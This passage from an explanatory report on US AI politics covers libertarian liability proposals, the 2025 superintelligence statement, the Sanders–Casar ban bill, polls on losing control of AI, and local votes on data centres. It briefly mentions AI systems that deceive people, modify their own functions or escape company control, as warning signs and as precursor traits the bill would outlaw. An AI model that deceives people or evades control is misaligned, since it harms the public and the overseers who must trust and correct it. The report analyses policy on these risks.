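Most libertarians accept that the law should protect people from harm by others, and driverless cars can harm pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. The Minnesota bill that Scribner supported requires companies to report collisions, have adequate financial cover for accidents and tell emergency crews how to deal with the cars. Thierer and Frazier are critical of safety advocates but credit seat belts, bumpers and back-up cameras with reducing deaths and injuries.

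Cato accepts firm limits on government use of AI. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, wants Congress to stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could not otherwise obtain, and to require warrants or similar approval when the police use certain technologies. She also thinks an accountable human should be involved in any decision to take a life. She points out that her data proposals would not restrict the development of AI. They may cost data brokers some business, but they mostly restrain the state, so libertarians can support them without compromising their principles.

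For private companies, the most natural libertarian remedy is liability, which lets courts compensate victims without an agency approving products in advance. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their models cause even if they had taken reasonable care. Weil, a law professor, praised SB 1047 as a first step but found it too weak. His proposal would let companies judge how much caution is worth paying for.

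The economist Robin Hanson, who usually prefers markets to regulators and doubts that a sudden AI takeover is likely, made a more detailed proposal in *Foom Liability* (2023). Damages would equal (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M is a fixed amount, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI that improves itself or deliberately deceives people. If M and H were each $1 million, F were 2 and three warning signs contributed, the company would owe $16 million. Large penalties for small incidents would give companies a reason to prevent larger ones.

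Liability works less well as the potential harm grows. A company worth $50 billion might have a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would have a reason to spend only about a hundredth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a disaster of that size, or compensate anyone after human extinction. A libertarian who takes such risks seriously has a reason to accept some rules that apply before any harm occurs.

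### What libertarian voters think

Think tanks' positions cannot show what libertarian voters think, and most research on those voters predates the AI debate. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) used questionnaires on a website about morality to compare 11,994 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives. Libertarians valued individual liberty more than either group did and put less weight on every other moral principle. They also tended to rely more on reasoning than on emotion, and felt less closely tied to other people. Visitors to such a website are not typical of the public, so these findings may describe politically engaged libertarians better than casual ones.

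Libertarians might be expected to resist both government rules on AI and government use of AI against citizens. The closest recent evidence is a link O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found between individualism and attitudes to AI, but many people who score high on individualism would not call themselves libertarians.

The libertarian label is also a less reliable guide to views on regulation than it seems. Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 11% of Americans described themselves as libertarian and knew what the word meant, yet 41% of that group thought government regulation of business was necessary to protect the public interest. The main national polls on AI report results by party, not by whether respondents are libertarian. A poll of 1,000 adults would include about 110 self-described libertarians, so their results would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Pollsters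 would have to recruit extra libertarians to find out whether they agree with the think tanks.

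## Superintelligence and data centers

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, disagree on most issues, but both want to stop AI companies from building superintelligence. They also oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Many voters in both parties share these worries. This agreement needs explaining if people choose which AI risks to fear by party.

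### The 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. FLI later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

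FLI worked to get this range. CBS News described including Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. The list is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary Republicans think. But Bannon was already worried about AI. Four months earlier, Salon (2025) described him warning on his podcast about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself uncontrollably. Right-wing critics of AI often attacked Elon Musk because of his influence in the Trump administration, so they were not simply protecting their own side.

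The signatories did not have to agree on much beyond the one-sentence statement. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to determine whether scientists had reached a consensus.

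In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought companies should not develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure overstates the result, and the 64% is a better measure, because the 95% may include people who want superintelligence under some rules or have no opinion.

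### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their bill is much stricter than the statement. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also outlaw systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,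 to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than FLI does. FLI means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. A person who signed the 2025 statement to prevent a future danger could reasonably oppose a bill that might outlaw a product already on sale.

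Employees of AI companies are among the bill's supporters. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Leading Democrats have been more cautious. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they agreed with Sanders that AI executives should stop building machines humans cannot control. Only one answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI in mid-September, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll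 Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

Neither Bannon, Beck nor any Republican officeholder appears to have endorsed the bill. Bannon came closest on 15 September, when he spoke after Sanders at an FLI event in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi 2026) reports that both men called for stronger restrictions and attacked the power of the technology companies. But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether.

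Bannon's position doesn't look like solution aversion, because he rejects Sanders's treaty without playing down the danger. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also accepts the danger without endorsing the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Sen. Bernie Sanders does not seem to pick his targets by their politics. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, criticises OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for losing control of AI systems and for failing to act on earlier promises to stop if development became unsafe. Most Democrats had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon six months before, so someone who judged AI companies by who opposed them might have left Anthropic out.

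### Polls on losing control

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a campaign group, also asked likely voters about control over AI in its June 2026 survey. The table shows results from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Statement or proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| The risk of losing control is serious and Congress should see that someone addresses it | 87% | 82% | 5 |
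| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| The United States should restrict exports of AI to its adversaries | 61% | 72% | 11 |

The first three gaps are small enough to be due to chance. AIPI asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with these three statements, a format that tends to produce agreement, especially when a statement mentions no drawbacks, such as an off switch interrupting useful services. AIPI did not define the switch, which might mean anything from cutting a building's power to controlling who can buy the necessary chips. The gap on exports was wider, with Republicans more in favour of restrictions. Like Sanders and Bannon, voters agreed that AI needed controlling but differed somewhat on what to do about other countries.

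AIPI's other questions show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. It asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, which is close to what the 2025 statement demanded. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Many people who seem to support a ban would accept something milder, but a poll can show this only if it includes a milder option.

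That explains an apparent conflict with a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. In early September it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and 68% said they would support it, Common Dreams reported. The sponsors had not yet released the full text, so respondents were judging a description. A voter can support the bill as an improvement on having no rules and still prefer AIPI's safety standards. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That result doesn't show whether they wanted Congress to ban it.

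A poll on the website of FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found a larger gap between voters. Respondents chose between human control of AI, with companies held accountable for harm, and fast development in which "markets decide what works". The first option was supported by 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters. The wording made that option more attractive, but the two groups still differed by 16 points.

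Polls on human survival have more alarming results, but they show little about what people want. In Politico's September poll, most people thought AI might destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if the country might fall behind. Respondents to the off-switch question didn't have to consider giving up a lead over China.

No pollster appears to have tested whether Sanders's name changes opinion of the bill. Researchers could describe its contents to all respondents and tell a randomly chosen half that Sanders and Casar wrote it. If Republican support were much lower in that half, some of the agreement would depend on people not knowing who wrote the bill. Sanders's name might also raise support among Democrats, making a bill with bipartisan appeal look partisan.

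### Voting on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states made binding decisions on local measures about data centres, siding against the industry in nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures, which would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

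North Dakota is one of the most Republican states, but one town's vote is not evidence of a partisan pattern. The other results do not show how Republicans and Democrats voted within each town. Researchers could compare each precinct's vote on data centres with its vote for Congress on the same ballot. If a restriction passed in a precinct that voted 70% Republican, many Republicans must have supported it. The results overstate national opposition because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Democrats did well across the country that day, so turnout may also have favoured opponents.

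National polls show a partisan difference. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a Navigator Research survey from December 2025 in which 36% of registered voters supported a new data centre in their community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Republicans supported it by a margin of 15 points, while Democrats opposed it by 5. A few months later, a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that nearly half of adults opposed new AI data centres in their area, 31% strongly, and 21% were in favour, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The surveys used different samples and questions, so opposition may have grown by less than the figures suggest.

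In the AIPI survey, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would bar a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. That 14-point gap is much wider than the partisan gaps on losing control of AI. Still, enough Republicans oppose a local data centre that they could decide a vote in a conservative town.

### Bills, water and land

Local harm gives people of any party reasons to oppose a data centre. In Navigator's survey, voters of both parties worried most that data centres would use too much energy and raise local utility bills.

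A data centre can raise electricity bills because the power company may have to build plants and lines to supply it, and regulators may let the company recover the cost from all its customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new equipment costs $100 million a year and the data centre pays 60% of it. If 500,000 households split the other $40 million equally, each pays $80 more a year, whether they voted for Trump or Harris. Many data centres also use large amounts of water for cooling, which matters to farmers in dry areas, and neighbours may object to the noise or the loss of open land.

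Local interests can also make people support a data center. Navigator's respondents found well-paid union jobs and tax revenue the most appealing benefits. A landowner who hopes to sell may vote differently from a neighbour in the same party who would get only the noise of the cooling fans.

Most of these objections apply to a particular building, not to AI in general. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have tried to connect the two. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would stop data center construction nationwide until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI's dangers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites AI executives who have said they would like to slow down. A Republican who votes against a data center because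 of water has no obvious reason to support that bill, and opposing it would not be inconsistent, since a town's water supply does not justify a national halt. The local votes are therefore poor evidence of support for Sanders's approach to AI.

Local harm, such as higher electricity bills, cannot explain the agreement on superintelligence, because superintelligence has not caused any. People who worry about it have to rely on what experts and politicians tell them, so party leaders should be able to change their views more easily than views on data centers.

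### Questions few people would refuse

Vague questions explain some of the agreement on superintelligence but much less of the opposition to data centres. An off switch seems to have no drawbacks, while a town that rejects a data centre gives up jobs and tax revenue. Still, the result of a ballot measure can depend on which kind of restriction it offers. When AIPI asked voters to choose between a local ban and a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety, transparency and worker-protection rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centre. Navigator found much more support for building data centres with protections for consumers and the environment than for trying to stop them.

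AIPI also overstates its result by saying that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a data centre with guardrails. Those figures seem to come from the question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When the alternative was a ban, fewer than half of all voters chose the regulated data centre.

A University of Maryland survey in August 2025 presented the argument that regulating AI might harm innovation. Majorities of both parties found some merit in it but still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The surveys therefore suggest that many voters in both parties want enforceable rules on advanced AI, but they don't show that both parties would support the Sanders–Casar bill.

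### Before the parties take sides

Voters may also agree because they have not yet learned which side their party is on. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, although earlier disruptive technologies had often caused political conflict. In Navigator's December survey, 23% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most said they trusted neither or did not know. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, said either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach.

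Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on AI regulation. Navigator found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more of it in December 2025. By October 2026 the gap had grown from 4 points to 13. A change of that size could be due to chance, but the partisan gap over the reputations of AI companies has widened in the same direction. Possible Democratic presidential candidates have also begun to publish plans for regulating AI.

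Trump has given Republicans a clear signal in the other direction. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Two weeks later, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Evidently not all Republicans had adopted his view, though some may never have heard the speech.

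The history of climate policy gives reason to doubt that this agreement will last. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned in 1988 on fighting the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty that he had signed. The treaty set broad aims without binding limits on emissions. When the House voted in 2009 on a bill to cap emissions, only eight Republicans supported it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence resembles the treaty, because people could support it without accepting any particular burden. The Sanders–Casar bill has moved to binding legislation, the stage at which agreement on climate failed. It has no Republican sponsor.

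Nuclear power is a closer parallel to data centres, since both involve large buildings that worry their neighbours. In 1976 voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict nuclear plants, whereas data-centre restrictions have so far done well in town and county votes. Republicans later became more favourable to nuclear power than Democrats, but Nevada politicians of both parties have still spent decades opposing a plan to bury the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, because the waste would be in their state. In places where people expect to pay for data centres, opposition to them could similarly survive a national split over AI. Agreement about superintelligence has no such local basis, so it is more likely to break down if Republican leaders follow Trump.
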